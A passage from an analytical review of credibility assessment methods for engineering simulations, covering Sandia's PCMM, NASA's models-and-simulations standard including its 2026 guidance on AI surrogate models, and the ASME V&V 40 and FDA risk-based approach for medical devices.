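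The scoring went less well. Several people on the thermal-mechanical team scored the same sub-elements, and their scores showed a "relatively large scatter". The team then reached consensus in an ad hoc way, which it attributed to group dynamics, the large number of sub-elements, or both. It had little confidence in scores that combined several kinds of physics and several components, and suggested assessing groups of two or three separately. The B61 team complained that the results were subjective and made projects hard to compare. The neutron tube team called the scheme too complicated and too subjective, and wanted examples of what it was supposed to assess.

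This is useful but limited evidence of inconsistent scoring. Hills and colleagues don't quantify the scatter, and some of it may reflect differences in expertise rather than unclear descriptors. They define consistency as, roughly, getting the same results from the same process. To test that, two teams would have to score the same simulation independently, and none of the trials did this. No one scored a project with both the old and the new text either, so the trials can't show whether the rewrite helped.

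The QASPR team dealt with differences in expertise by letting people score only the parts they knew. The circuit analyst, for instance, contributed to four of the six elements. The lead developers of the two codes contributed to every element for their own code. This approach saves time and avoids uninformed scores, but fewer people score each item, so disagreement is less likely to surface.

Customer involvement was the other weak point. In the B61 work, the users' representative had too little interest or knowledge to set target levels. In the thermal-mechanical trial, the customer tended to leave the targets to the simulation experts, and in QASPR the stakeholder scored nothing. Only the neutron tube team listed a customer separately from its stakeholder, and it concluded that customer involvement was "absolutely essential". If analysts set the target levels themselves, a small gap between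 score and target may mean only that the target was easy.

Several people thought the process was too demanding. The thermal-mechanical team advised planning meetings about a month ahead, and even then did not always get a balanced group. The neutron tube team found the process too rigorous for the purpose and too costly for general use. The B61 team considered a formal credibility assessment premature while Sandia had no formal process for validation, verification or the design of experiments. It also said that constant changes to the PCMM had discouraged people from adopting it.

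### The remedies

The fourth generation's instructions no longer allow one analyst to fill in the table alone. They require an assessment team with at least one customer, one analyst, one code developer, one experimentalist and one PCMM specialist. The team checks that the project is ready, meets to learn the process, and picks the elements that matter to the customer. Members then separately score the parts they understand and meet to compare scores. At a final meeting, they record what the assessment has changed and what they have learned.

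If team members cannot agree on a level, the tool records the range. The rewrite had dropped radar plots from the spreadsheet, but both the thermal-mechanical team and the milestone's review panel asked for them back. The new plots show the lowest, the mean or median, and the highest level that team members gave each element. The three-number summary of 2007 instead described the spread across elements. Showing the range is probably the best of the remedies, because a range from 1 to 3 reveals disagreement that a negotiated 2 would hide.

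Hills and colleagues also removed the word "Maturity" from the column headings, along with the descriptions of low and high consequence, which had fit awkwardly there since 2007. The headings now read only "Level 0" to "Level 3". Hills and colleagues call this a large change in philosophy. They say that grading simulations was never really the goal, and that the implied grade had been a major obstacle to using the PCMM for communication.

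The change probably did not work. The B61 team used the version without the word and still complained about the "grading scale", which it found too coarse at the bottom and very discouraging. Its members could not tell whether a 0 meant that nobody had done any work or only that nobody had done anything worthwhile. In the same year, Kelly, Rider and colleagues proposed applying the PCMM to programs that simulate supercomputer hardware, because they thought few of these programs made predictions that could be defended. Their paper, *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, uses level 0 as a reproach in its title and describes the model's technical areas as "examined, graded". Rider was an author of both papers. People will read numbers on an ordered scale as grades, especially when each number comes with a target.

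After the trials, Sandia expanded the table to nine elements. A new one covers how well the team understands the customer's requirements. Two others cover the experimental data, one for calibration and one for validation. Validation was split into two elements, one for the hierarchy of tests and one for individual comparisons. The old physics element had repeatedly confused people, so Sandia divided its contents among the validation and data elements.

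Some of the new descriptors fix faults in the 2007 table. A team still gets credit for geometric detail, but a separate sub-element now requires the team to measure how much the major features affect the result. Solution verification no longer requires the numerical error to be small, which makes it consistent with the principle of grading evidence rather than accuracy. At level 2, a team must estimate the error, report it as error bars and explain how far the estimate can be trusted.

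Another new sub-element compares the test conditions with those of the intended use. The score is level 3 if the tests cover all the conditions of use, level 2 if they cover some, level 1 if they cover none, and level 0 if nobody has checked. The bracket's designers could not test it at any load they expect in the landing, so they would score level 1. That score is informative, but they could not raise it with more tests, or more careful ones, at the same load. A weapons laboratory that can't run full-scale tests will have to accept some scores like this.

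The nine elements contain 39 sub-elements with four levels each, so the table has 156 descriptors, compared with 24 cells in the original. Hills and colleagues made the table more precise but harder to use, although the teams had already called the trial version too complicated and some had asked for a "lite" one. None of the trials tested the nine-element version. Hills and colleagues wanted Sandia to freeze it for several years so that people could gain experience with it.

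They seriously considered including an element for the analyst's skill, but left it out because it was "too hot to handle". Rider and colleagues later wrote that the person running a code can affect the results more than the choice of model, and that hardly anyone assesses this.

### Preconditions and the PIRT

Some people who worked on a 2012 study of mechanical failure thought that a project should meet certain conditions before anyone assessed it. Hills and colleagues took up the idea and called the conditions gatekeepers. The project needs a team leader, suitable assessors and a clear statement of what the customer requires. The analysts must be able to mesh problems like the intended one, run them on available computers, and show at least one comparison with physical data. Without these, an assessment would take a lot of work and show only that little is known yet.

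The project also needs a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT), which lists the physical phenomena that matter for an application and rates how important each one is and how well the simulation handles it. Without it, assessors have no agreed basis for deciding which features are "important" or "major", and many of the descriptors depend on those words. The trials had shown that some projects had no PIRT and, more worryingly, that some participants did not know what one was. The new rule is not quite consistent, because Hills and colleagues write that a project without a PIRT can't have a PCMM assessment, but their table has a level 0 for projects with no relevant PIRT.

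Rider and colleagues illustrate the PIRT with a project on predicting metal failure when a punch strikes a clamped plate. The team rated the importance of each phenomenon as high, medium or low, based on the consequences of modeling it wrongly. It then gave the same kind of rating to the mathematical model, its implementation in the code, and its validation. The paper has a 2015 report number, but the project may well be older, since Rider and colleagues count only three generations of the PCMM and Sandia had completed a study of puncture failure in 2012.

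Colours show where adequacy falls short of importance. For a phenomenon of high importance, a high adequacy rating is green, a medium one yellow and a low one red. For medium importance, a low rating is yellow and anything higher is green. For low importance, every rating is green. The last column below applies these colours to the project's final ratings.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Mathematical model | Implementation in code | Validation | Worst colour |
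|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large elastic-plastic deformation of metals | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yellow |
| Ductile material failure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Red |
| Contact | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yellow |
| Friction between punch and test item | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Yellow |
| Enforcement of boundary conditions | Low | High | High | Low | Green |
| Inertial loads | High | High | High | Medium | Yellow |

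The red entry for ductile failure did not worry the team, because the project's purpose was to study ductile failure. The model also assumed, as a boundary condition, that the plate did not slip in its clamp. The team first rated this assumption as highly important and poorly validated, which made its entry red too. After several tests, the experimentalists examined the clamp and judged that the plate had not slipped. The team then changed the assumption's importance rating to low, which turned the entry green.

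The colour is reasonable, but the team changed the wrong rating. Slipping was just as important after the inspection as before it, because it would still have spoiled the prediction. The team had gained evidence that the assumption held, which belongs under validation. Anyone who reuses the table for a different clamp will read that slipping hardly matters.

The project set a target of level 2 for every element of the PCMM assessment, apparently following the unwritten rule. Solution verification and validation fell short of it. Rider and colleagues want stakeholders to respond to such a gap by either agreeing on a plan to reduce it or accepting it and lowering the required level. They note that teams often lack the money, time or technical means to close a gap. Accepting a gap openly is sensible, but later readers also need to know the original target. Otherwise, they can't tell a project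 that lowered its requirements from one that met them.

### Use after 2013

While Hills and colleagues were finishing their report, Sandia was drafting recommended practices for simulation on the B61-12 and W88 Alt weapons programmes. The draft specified a PCMM assessment wherever simulation contributed significantly to qualifying a system or to another high-consequence decision. Pilch had asked whether any generation of the PCMM helped analysts do better analysis, and how to measure its benefit against its cost. Hills and colleagues wrote that these questions had not yet been answered.

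By then, Rider and colleagues had come to see the PCMM more as a tool for communication and planning than for assessment. They describe it as a menu of things to consider, from which a project may skip items if it can justify doing so, and they too want a simpler version. They also call "independent V&V", in which outside specialists judge a simulation's quality, one of the worst ideas their field has had. They say that simulation teams respond by trying to ignore or defeat the specialists, and that the specialists would achieve more as coaches.

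That is hard to reconcile with the fourth generation, which Rider and Witkowski co-wrote, because it reserves its higher levels for externally reviewed work. The trials give the coaching view some support, since most of the reported benefits came from conversations within the team. But the person who signs a certificate needs some assurance from people with no stake in the result, and a score that a code's developers helped assign, even with a coach, provides little of it.

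Sandia kept teaching the scheme. *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019) presents the PIRT as a prerequisite and ranks each phenomenon by its effect on a specific output quantity. In September of that year, Sandia staff taught a one-day course at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The timetable in *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Eckert, 2019) allows one hour for explaining the PCMM and another for applying it to an example, compared with the nine hours that Sandia's own experts had received in 2013.

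Sandia also built software for preparing PIRTs and PCMM assessments and storing the evidence behind them. Sandia says that the software supports the W80-4 and W87-1 weapons programmes and helps train new engineers, and that staff attach the evidence to archived analyses so later users can see how credible a model was. The software addresses a problem from the thermal-mechanical trial, whose team had found no good way to manage its evidence and had asked for a formal repository.

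*Predictive Capability Maturity Model Demonstration for Cylindrical Cavity Coupling Using Gemma* (Krueger, Jelsema and Pfeiffer, 2023) addresses the effort needed to produce the evidence. It presents workflows for Gemma, an electromagnetics code, that cover solution verification, calibration and validation, and input uncertainty, and it demonstrates them on a cylinder with a slot that lets in an outside field. Workflows like these could make the evidence easier to produce and more uniform, although experts still have to decide what level to assign. A web search found no later use of the PCMM at Sandia, including in 2025 and 2026.

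## NASA's credibility scale for models and simulations

While Sandia was writing the PCMM, NASA was building a credibility scale in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle during launch. During the flight, engineers used a simulation called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had cut into the shuttle's heat-protection tiles.

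Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues summarise the accident board's findings in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. Engineers on the Apollo programme used Crater to predict pits left by micrometeoroids, and NASA adapted the program to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. This piece of foam was 400 times larger than Crater's tested range allowed. The analyst had formal training but had used the program only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and because it ignored the denser lower layer of the tile. The mission's managers never received a full account of these assumptions or their uncertainties.

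The board traced the loss to a hole in the carbon front edge of the wing, not to the tiles, so a better tile simulation might not have revealed the fatal damage. Crater's result was also more alarming than the conclusion the engineers drew from it. But nobody knew how much to trust a result so far outside the tested range, and the decision-makers had no way of knowing this.

### From the interim standard to the 2008 scale

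In January 2004 the Diaz Team, a group looking for lessons that applied across NASA, called for a standard for developing, documenting and operating simulations. In July 2005 a task group reviewing the shuttle's return to flight gave NASA another reason for the standard when it complained that the agency had spent tens of millions of dollars on linked models without a formal development plan, clear objectives or any sensitivity analysis.

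Christopher Scolese, then NASA's chief engineer, asked for a credibility scale informally in March 2006 and formally in a memo that September. None of the Diaz Team's six objectives had mentioned one. Zang (2010), in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, quotes the chief engineer's explanation that NASA was "increasingly reliant on modeling and simulation". The interim standard followed in December 2006. Its main goal, according to NASA (2006), was to ensure that people making critical decisions learned how credible the results were. A critical decision is one that may affect human safety or mission success. NASA put a summary credibility scale in the main text and several multi-dimensional scales in an appendix.

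Blattnig, Green and colleagues, in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, later published a developed form of one of the appendix scales, with the PCMM among its influences. It has seven categories, four levels, no fractional scores and no combined score. They tried it on a statistical study of hurricane tracks since 1851, for which level 1 was enough in every category. The researcher gave his own work these scores:

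- code verification 1, solution verification 3, validation 1, prediction uncertainty 2
- technical review 3, process control 3, analyst qualifications 3

He thought most of the validation deserved a 4, but his assumption that the recorded tracks contained no errors was enough to limit the score to 1. He estimated the extra effort of meeting the level 3 criteria at 1 to 100 per cent, most likely 25 per cent.

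The permanent standard, NASA-STD-7009, came out on 11 July 2008 with a very different scale, written by a team from nine NASA centres. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes this Credibility Assessment Scale and is a companion to the paper of the same name cited above. The scale grades eight factors, NASA's term for elements, from 0 to 4. Level 0 means "insufficient evidence" for every factor, so the table below shows only levels 1 to 4.

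| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Conceptual and mathematical models checked | Tests of the code's key features | Formal estimates of numerical error | Numerical error small for all important features |
| Validation | Agreement with textbook cases | Agreement with experiments or better simulations on simple problems | Agreement with experiments close to the real case | Agreement with measurements on the real system in use |
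| Input pedigree | Inputs traceable to informal documents | Inputs traceable to formal documents | Inputs agree with experiments close to the real case | Inputs agree with measurements on the real system in use |
| Results uncertainty | Qualitative estimate | Numerical estimate from single-valued runs or expert opinion | Estimate from runs that treat inputs as uncertain | The same, with numerical analysis added |
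| Results robustness | Sensitivities estimated by analogy | Sensitivities known for a few parameters | Known for many parameters | Known for most, including all the most sensitive |
| Use history | Passes simple tests | Earlier use in critical decisions | Mission data confirmed earlier predictions | De facto standard |
| Management | Defined roles | Documented process | Team measures how repeatable its results are | Team uses the measurements to improve |
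| People qualifications | Science or engineering degree | Degree, formal training and some experience | Advanced degree or long experience, with specific training | Extensive experience with this particular simulation |

The first two factors concern the simulation in general, the next three concern the particular results, and NASA calls the last three supporting evidence. Verification is a single factor, so one score covers both the correctness of the code and the numerical error. Level 0 can mean either that evidence is missing or that it is inadequate, the same ambiguity that Sandia's B61 team later disliked in the PCMM.

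For verification, validation and management, a team must meet every lower level before it can claim a higher one. For input pedigree, results uncertainty, results robustness and people qualifications, it only has to meet the level it claims. For use history, a team may skip level 1 but not level 2 or 3.

### The validation factor, level by level

The bracket from the opening section illustrates the validation factor. At level 0, its designers have not compared the model with anything useful. At level 1, they have shown that it agrees with textbook cases, such as the formula for a straight beam. Oberkampf and colleagues would count that comparison as code verification, but the NASA scale lets the same evidence count toward both verification and validation.

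Level 2 requires agreement on "unit problems", which capture one or more of the relevant physical effects. The designers might stretch a strip of the same steel and compare the result with the model. They could also show that the model agrees with a more detailed simulation, so a model can reach level 2 without an experiment.

Level 3 requires the simulation to agree with experiments on a "problem of interest". Engineers can test the actual system under conditions close to those it will face, or put a comparable system through the actual conditions. The rig tests qualify because they load real brackets, though with 500 newtons instead of 700. At level 4, the designers would have to measure the stress in the bracket during an actual hard landing.

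Agreement at each level must be "favorable", meaning that it meets criteria the project has chosen in advance with NASA's Technical Authority, which oversees engineering and isn't funded by the project. The prediction for the rig was 5 per cent low. With the same evidence, the designers would reach level 3 if the project had chosen to accept errors of up to 10 per cent, but would stay at level 2 if it had chosen a limit of 3 per cent.

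Under the PCMM, by contrast, a team could score 3 for carefully measuring a large disagreement between the model and experiment. A decision-maker can tell from a NASA validation score that the model passed a test, but the score partly depends on how hard the test was, so a 3 in one project may not equal a 3 in another.

Simulations also cannot reach the top level in most of the cases the scale was written for. Blattnig and colleagues noted about their earlier scale that a team with measurements from the real system in its real environment would not need the simulation to make the decision.

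### Combining the scores

In five of the factors (verification, validation, input pedigree, results uncertainty and results robustness), assessors score the evidence and the technical review of it separately. The review scores 1 for a favourable informal review inside the organisation, 2 for a formal internal one, and 3 for an external one. It scores 4 if the external reviewers have also evaluated the factor independently. With E for the evidence score, R for the review score and w for the weight given to review, the factor score is

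F = (1 − w)E + wR, where w is at most 0.3.

If the bracket's designers have an evidence score of 3 but only an informal internal review, and they give review the full weight of 0.3, their validation score is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. If they give review no weight, they score 3. The rule allows this choice, but the project must report its weights to the decision-maker. In their slides on NASA's experience with the standard, *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, Zang, Barth and colleagues say that review can shift a score by at most one level. The formula allows slightly more, since an evidence score of 0 and a review score of 4 give 1.2.

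The overall score is the lowest of the eight factor scores:

overall score = min(F₁, F₂, …, F₈).

Earlier drafts used a weighted average. NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced it with the minimum at the final review, arguing that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Oberkampf and colleagues had made the same comparison when they advised against any combined score. The minimum prevents a team from hiding a weak factor behind strong ones, but it also treats a 1 for verification and a 1 for people qualifications as equally serious, which nothing in the level definitions supports.

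Because of this rule, one weak factor in a simulation can also limit the overall score of another simulation that uses its output as input. If the second simulation has no measurements to check that input against, its evidence score for input pedigree depends on the first simulation's overall score, which must be above 3.5 for level 4, above 3 for level 3, above 2 for level 2 and above 1 for level 1.

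### Scores for the James Webb Space Telescope

In 2008, Babula and colleagues applied the scale to a model of how the James Webb Space Telescope would vibrate in orbit. The model had about a million degrees of freedom and ran on NASTRAN, a commercial code for structural analysis. Vibration blurs the telescope's images, but the whole telescope was too big for a vibration test on the ground, so much of the evidence that it would work had to come from simulation.

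NASA had tested little of the hardware by then, so the assessors scored the evidence they expected to have just before launch, assuming every test and review would go as planned. They gave technical review the maximum weight of 0.3.

| Factor | Evidence | Review | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Validation | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Results uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
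| Results robustness | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Use history | – | – | 4.0 |
| Management | – | – | 3.0 |
| People qualifications | – | – | 4.0 |

The overall score is 1.3, although the average is 2.9. The verification score was low because paperwork was missing, not because of any known fault. The vendor's manual showed that NASTRAN gives correct answers for simple beams and plates, which earned level 1. Level 2 required records of the vendor's software tests. The team assumed these existed but had not asked for them, and the vendor might have refused to release them. Those records would have raised the verification score to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.0, and the overall score to 2.0 as well, without any change to the simulation. The same code scored 4 for use history because it was a de facto standard, and the assessors called the combination a "catch 22".

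Some other scores were debatable too. The assessors called the 3 for validation arguable. It relied on separate tests of the telescope's main parts, and the team planned to test two of these parts at room temperature although they would operate in extreme cold. The assessors also admitted that several commercial codes compete with NASTRAN, so the claim that it was the de facto standard was hard to defend.

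The review scores depended partly on which NASA centre did the review. A team at Goddard Space Flight Center ran its own simulations to check the contractor's, but Goddard also managed the project, so its work counted as internal review. If another NASA centre had done the same work, all five review scores would have been 4 and the overall score would have been 1.9.

The assessors had wanted to score the two complete simulations of image jitter that used this structural model, but found that too difficult because the scale had no rules for simulations built from several others. They scored only the shared structural model. The thermal-mechanical team at Sandia later had a similar problem with the PCMM.

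### How engineers received it

NASA's most senior managers supported the standard, but Zang and colleagues report resistance to it, mainly because of the documentation and the credibility scale. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory accepted the requirements but objected to the scale. Its project managers wanted to see the raw data rather than a score, and they preferred an optional checklist. Some engineers thought the scale questioned their competence. The factor they disliked most, people qualifications, also strongly influenced decision-makers. NASA's experience suggests that the PCMM's developers at Sandia judged the likely reaction correctly when they left out analyst skill.

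The time needed to apply the standard seems modest, but the evidence on cost is mixed. The chief engineer for systems engineering on Ares I-X, a test rocket, took about a day to read the standard, do the assessment and prepare 20 slides. Lockheed Martin estimated that the standard would add a few per cent to its simulation costs on the Orion spacecraft. But the company already had a level 3 rating on the Capability Maturity Model Integration, so its own procedures covered everything in the standard except uncertainty quantification and the credibility assessment.

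### The 2024 standard

NASA revised the standard in 2016 and again on 5 March 2024. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, splits the credibility assessment into a capability assessment, which covers the simulation as its developers release it, and a results assessment, which covers one use of it. The table matches the old factors to the new ones.

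| 2008 scale | Capability assessment (5 factors) | Results assessment (6 factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verification | – |
| Validation | Validation | – |
| Input pedigree | Data pedigree | Input pedigree |
| Results uncertainty | – | Uncertainty characterization |
| Results robustness | – | Results robustness |
| Technical review (part of five factors) | Development technical review | Use/analysis technical review |
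| Management | Development process/product management | Use process/product management |
| No equivalent | – | Use assessment |
| Use history | No longer a factor | No longer a factor |
| People qualifications | No longer a factor | No longer a factor |

The split helps when many projects share a code, since each can reuse the capability assessment and add its own results assessment. Technical review now has its own factors, so a good review no longer raises the score for weak evidence. NASA says solution verification takes place each time somebody uses the simulation, yet verification appears only in the capability assessment. The numerical error in a particular result presumably has to go under uncertainty characterization.

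The new use assessment checks whether a team's proposed use of a simulation is among its permissible uses, which the developers define when they release it. If the bracket model's permissible uses stopped at 500 newtons, a landing at 700 would fall outside them. The engineers could still run the calculation, but they would have to attach a warning to the results, stating which limit they had exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. The shuttle's managers would have learned from such a warning on Crater's results that the foam was 400 times too large.

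NASA also separates criticality from risk more clearly than it did in 2008, when it used the term "risk assessment" for its method of deciding which simulations the standard covered. That method placed each simulation on a grid whose axes were the consequence of a poor decision and the simulation's influence on that decision. A simulation was in scope if it had at least a significant influence on a decision with critical or catastrophic consequences, or a moderate influence on one with catastrophic consequences. A low value on either axis put it out of scope, and the project could decide about the cases in between. "Catastrophic" consequences included deaths, a missed launch window and a cost overrun above 50 per cent.

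In the 2024 version, this comparison is the criticality assessment, which helps a project set a threshold for each factor. A separate risk assessment focuses on what could go wrong if someone relies on the results. It draws on the criticality, the uncertainty, known defects, technical review findings, both credibility assessments and the qualifications of the people involved. Because consequences can change the threshold but not the score, this arrangement satisfies the main concern Oberkampf and colleagues had about risk.

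NASA sets no minimum level for any factor. It requires only that projects set thresholds and report the levels they achieve. A report to a decision-maker must include:

- the best estimate of the result, with its uncertainty and how the team estimated it
- the level for each capability and results factor, and its gap from the threshold
- warnings about unmet acceptance criteria, violated assumptions or limits, software errors, unresolved defects, waived requirements, setup problems and an unfavourable use assessment
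- the findings of any technical reviews, and the qualifications of the developers and analysts
- the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting them

These requirements do not include an overall score. Qualifications are now descriptions instead of grades, which may be easier for engineers to accept and still gives decision-makers the information they wanted.

A team that has no estimate of its uncertainty can comply by saying so. Zang and colleagues described this option as controversial in the first standard, with project managers in favour of it and many researchers against. The requirement is weak, but the shuttle's managers were not given even a plain statement that the uncertainty was unknown. The standard as a whole is also weaker than its wording suggests, because it binds a NASA project only when a directive or contract cites it.

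### Guidance on artificial intelligence models

NASA (2026) explains how to apply the standard to artificial intelligence (AI) in a revised handbook, NASA-HDBK-7009B, which offers guidance and adds no requirements. The posted file is almost certainly the approved version, because a NASA official signed the foreword on behalf of the chief engineer on 3 February 2026, the approval date on the cover. The page headers from the foreword onwards still include the word "DRAFT", almost certainly left over from an earlier stage. The revision log gives a different date, 24 September 2025, which may be when the text was finished.

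NASA generally wants engineers to treat AI models like any other simulation under the standard, while recognising that they bring extra risks. An AI model may be the simulation itself, produce inputs for one, or automate some step in building or using one. The standard applies most clearly when the AI predicts how a real system will respond, or plays a large part in producing that prediction. It applies less to chatbots, image generators and transcription tools that only help with the work, and NASA would have engineers judge these by criteria from the AI field. Automatic notes are an exception when their exact accuracy matters, for example in a record of validation tests. If engineers use AI to analyse a simulation's output, such as by sorting results into clusters, they should assess how this affects credibility.

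AI models commonly serve as fast surrogates for slower simulations. NASA says that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limits of the simulation it imitates, plus its own. Suppose the bracket's designers trained a neural network on thousands of runs of their model. Even if the network matched the model perfectly, its predictions would still be 5 per cent below the rig measurements. A machine-learning surrogate that supports a critical decision needs the same credibility and risk assessments as any other simulation.

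For the assessment itself, NASA compares AI models to other statistical models. A team should explain where the training data came from and what it assumed about them, explain its choices in building and training the model, and test the model on data it did not use for training. NASA considers the selection and preparation of data perhaps the most important part of the evidence, and suggests that teams show four things:

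- They have enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs.
- The data cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- They have looked for coincidental patterns in the data.
- The data are not so clean that the model will fail on noisy real inputs.

Evidence for verification should also show that the network is complex enough to reproduce the range of the system's behaviour, but not so complex that it may learn coincidences in its training data.

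Most of this is sound advice, and the second and fourth points address common reasons why a model does well in tests and badly in use. The first point is doubtful if taken literally. Many modern networks have more parameters than training examples, so the data can't determine each parameter, yet some of these networks predict well on new data. A project that applied the condition strictly would reject those networks, and the handbook section offers no other test of whether a team has enough data. The section also contains no suggested levels or thresholds specific to AI, and no request that a team explain how a trained network reaches its answers.

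NASA acknowledges that some AI models may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. It compares them to commercial and web-based software whose workings the user can't inspect. Even models described as open often come with their parameters but without their training data. This is a harder version of the NASTRAN problem, because the telescope team at least had a manual with worked examples and a long record of successful missions. A team could still test a closed AI model against its own measurements and earn credit for validation. But it might have no evidence of data pedigree, which would mean level 0 under the 2008 definition.

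## Medical devices: credibility goals set by risk

Under NASA's 2024 standard, projects set their own thresholds for evidence. In medicine, a regulator decides whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough, so deciding how much evidence a model needs is a central part of the method. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, its standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018 after working with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), device companies and software suppliers. Its main principle, as Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues describe it, is that the credibility a model needs should match the risk of using it. They say a lack of agreement on how much validation is enough had held back wider acceptance of simulations, especially by regulators.

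In November 2023, FDA published *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance that builds on the standard. FDA staff explained the guidance in a webinar of the same name (2024).

### The order of work

A team using V&V 40 starts with the question of interest, which should be specific and about the device or the patient, not the model. FDA staff consider "Is the device safe?" too broad. Their example of a good question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading.

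The team then states the context of use, which V&V 40 defines as the model's role in answering the question. The statement covers what the team will simulate, how it will use the outputs, and which bench tests, animal studies or clinical data will also serve as evidence. For the implant, the team might combine computed stresses with laboratory fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor. *In silico trials* points out that experiments could usually answer the same question, so the team can choose how much to rely on the model.

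Next, before it sees any results, the team assesses the model risk and uses it to set a credibility goal for each of 13 factors. It then gathers evidence and judges whether that evidence is adequate for the context of use. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, slides that the committee prepared before it published the standard, allows a team that can't carry out the plan to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals.

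### Model risk

Model risk is the possibility that the model will lead to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines model influence, which is how much the model counts in the decision compared with other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision could be. FDA recommends that manufacturers consider both the severity and the probability of the harm, and read the overall risk from a grid like the one NASA used in 2008. A simple version of the grid rates influence (I) and consequence (C) as 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, and combines them as

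R = I + C − 1,

so the model risk R runs from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A model with little influence on a very serious decision gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, or medium.

This step assesses the harm that would follow if the model were wrong, not the model's robustness. FDA staff confirmed this at the webinar when an engineer asked which of the two it assessed. A thoroughly tested model and an untested one therefore have the same model risk if they do the same job.

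A model's influence depends on its context of use. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of simulations of artificial heart valves, combines computed results on clotting and blood damage with experiments. But a simulation of how well blood flows through the valve may replace the laboratory test altogether. The model has more influence when it replaces the test, although clotting may be the more dangerous failure.

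Consequence should depend only on the question, and FDA staff stress that it has nothing to do with the model, but not everyone defines it that way. ASME's early slides defined it as the impact if the simulation's results prove incorrect. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, a study of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump, likewise defines it as the possibility that incorrect model results might harm patients.

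The difference between the definitions can change the credibility goals. If a bench test would catch most of a model's mistakes, the test lowers the model's influence. Under the looser definition it also lowers the consequence, because incorrect results are less likely to hurt anyone. FDA's definition prevents the same safeguard from reducing the risk twice in this way.

### Thirteen factors without fixed levels

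The 13 factors, as listed in *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, fall into three groups.

| Group | Part | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Code | 1. Software quality assurance; 2. Numerical code verification |
| Verification | Calculation | 3. Discretization error; 4. Numerical solver error; 5. Use error |
| Validation | Model | 6. Model form; 7. Model inputs |
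| Validation | Comparator | 8. Test samples; 9. Test conditions |
| Validation | Assessment | 10. Equivalency of input parameters; 11. Output comparison |
| Applicability | – | 12. Relevance of the quantities of interest; 13. Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use |

Most of this also appears in Sandia's table. Calculation verification is another name for solution verification, discretization error is the error from dividing the object into a mesh, and use error is human error. The comparator is whatever the team compares the model with, usually a laboratory experiment. "Equivalency of input parameters" refers to whether the simulation and the experiment had the same inputs, since we can learn little about a test at 480 newtons from a simulated load of 500.

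The applicability group is more prominent here than it was at Sandia in 2007. Under Factor 13, the bracket's designers would have to explain what their rig tests show about the harder landing.

Sandia and NASA wrote the levels into their scales. Under V&V 40 each factor has its own gradation, a list of activities in order of increasing rigour. The standard supplies gradations, most with three levels and some with two or four, and the FDA guidance lets manufacturers define their own gradations and even their own factors. In *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, slides by Pathmanathan (2024), the gradation for test samples is:

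- (a) a single sample
- (b) multiple samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
- (c) a statistically relevant number of samples

The bracket's designers loaded several brackets, so they would probably be at level (b). The ASME slides give a four-level example for comparing outputs. The first level is a visual comparison, and the second is a measurement of the differences between computed and experimental results. The third includes the uncertainty in the experiment, the simulation or both, and the fourth requires both uncertainties and the comparison error.

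The committee's draft of April 2012 had a single set of five numbered levels for the whole table, with descriptions that ranged from "unsophisticated" for low-risk uses to "sophisticated" for high-risk ones. By February 2014 the committee had replaced these levels with a separate list of activities for each factor. This removed risk from the descriptions of the evidence, much as Sandia had wanted, so that risk determined only the goal.

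Letting each team write its own gradations suits a field in which one team tests hip implants and another simulates the heart. But level (b) in one submission may be stricter than level (c) in another, and a manufacturer could write a gradation whose top level is easy to reach. A reader who sees only the letters therefore learns less than one who sees a PCMM score, and the scheme depends on someone outside the team reading the gradations.

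### One blood pump in two contexts of use

Morrison and colleagues illustrate the standard with a hypothetical centrifugal blood pump. To help show that the pump is safe, its makers predict haemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells, partly by simulating the blood flow. Morrison and colleagues apply the framework to different contexts of use of the model to show how much engineering judgement it takes.

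The ratings and numbers in this version of the example are invented. In the first context, surgeons use the pump for a few hours during a heart operation. The makers measure blood damage on the bench at every operating speed and use the model as supporting evidence. In the second, the pump supports a failing heart for weeks as a ventricular assist device. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (2026) describes this use as longer and higher-risk. Here the makers run bench tests at only some of the speeds and rely on the model for the rest.

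For the operation, the makers rate influence as low and consequence as medium, so R = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. For the assist device, they rate influence as medium and consequence as high, so R = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

They must now turn these risks into goals. FDA staff said that a medium risk could justify the middle level of a three-level gradation. If the risk falls between two levels, the default is the higher one. For a gradation with n levels, a formula that fits both statements is

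goal = n × R / 5, rounded up to a whole number.

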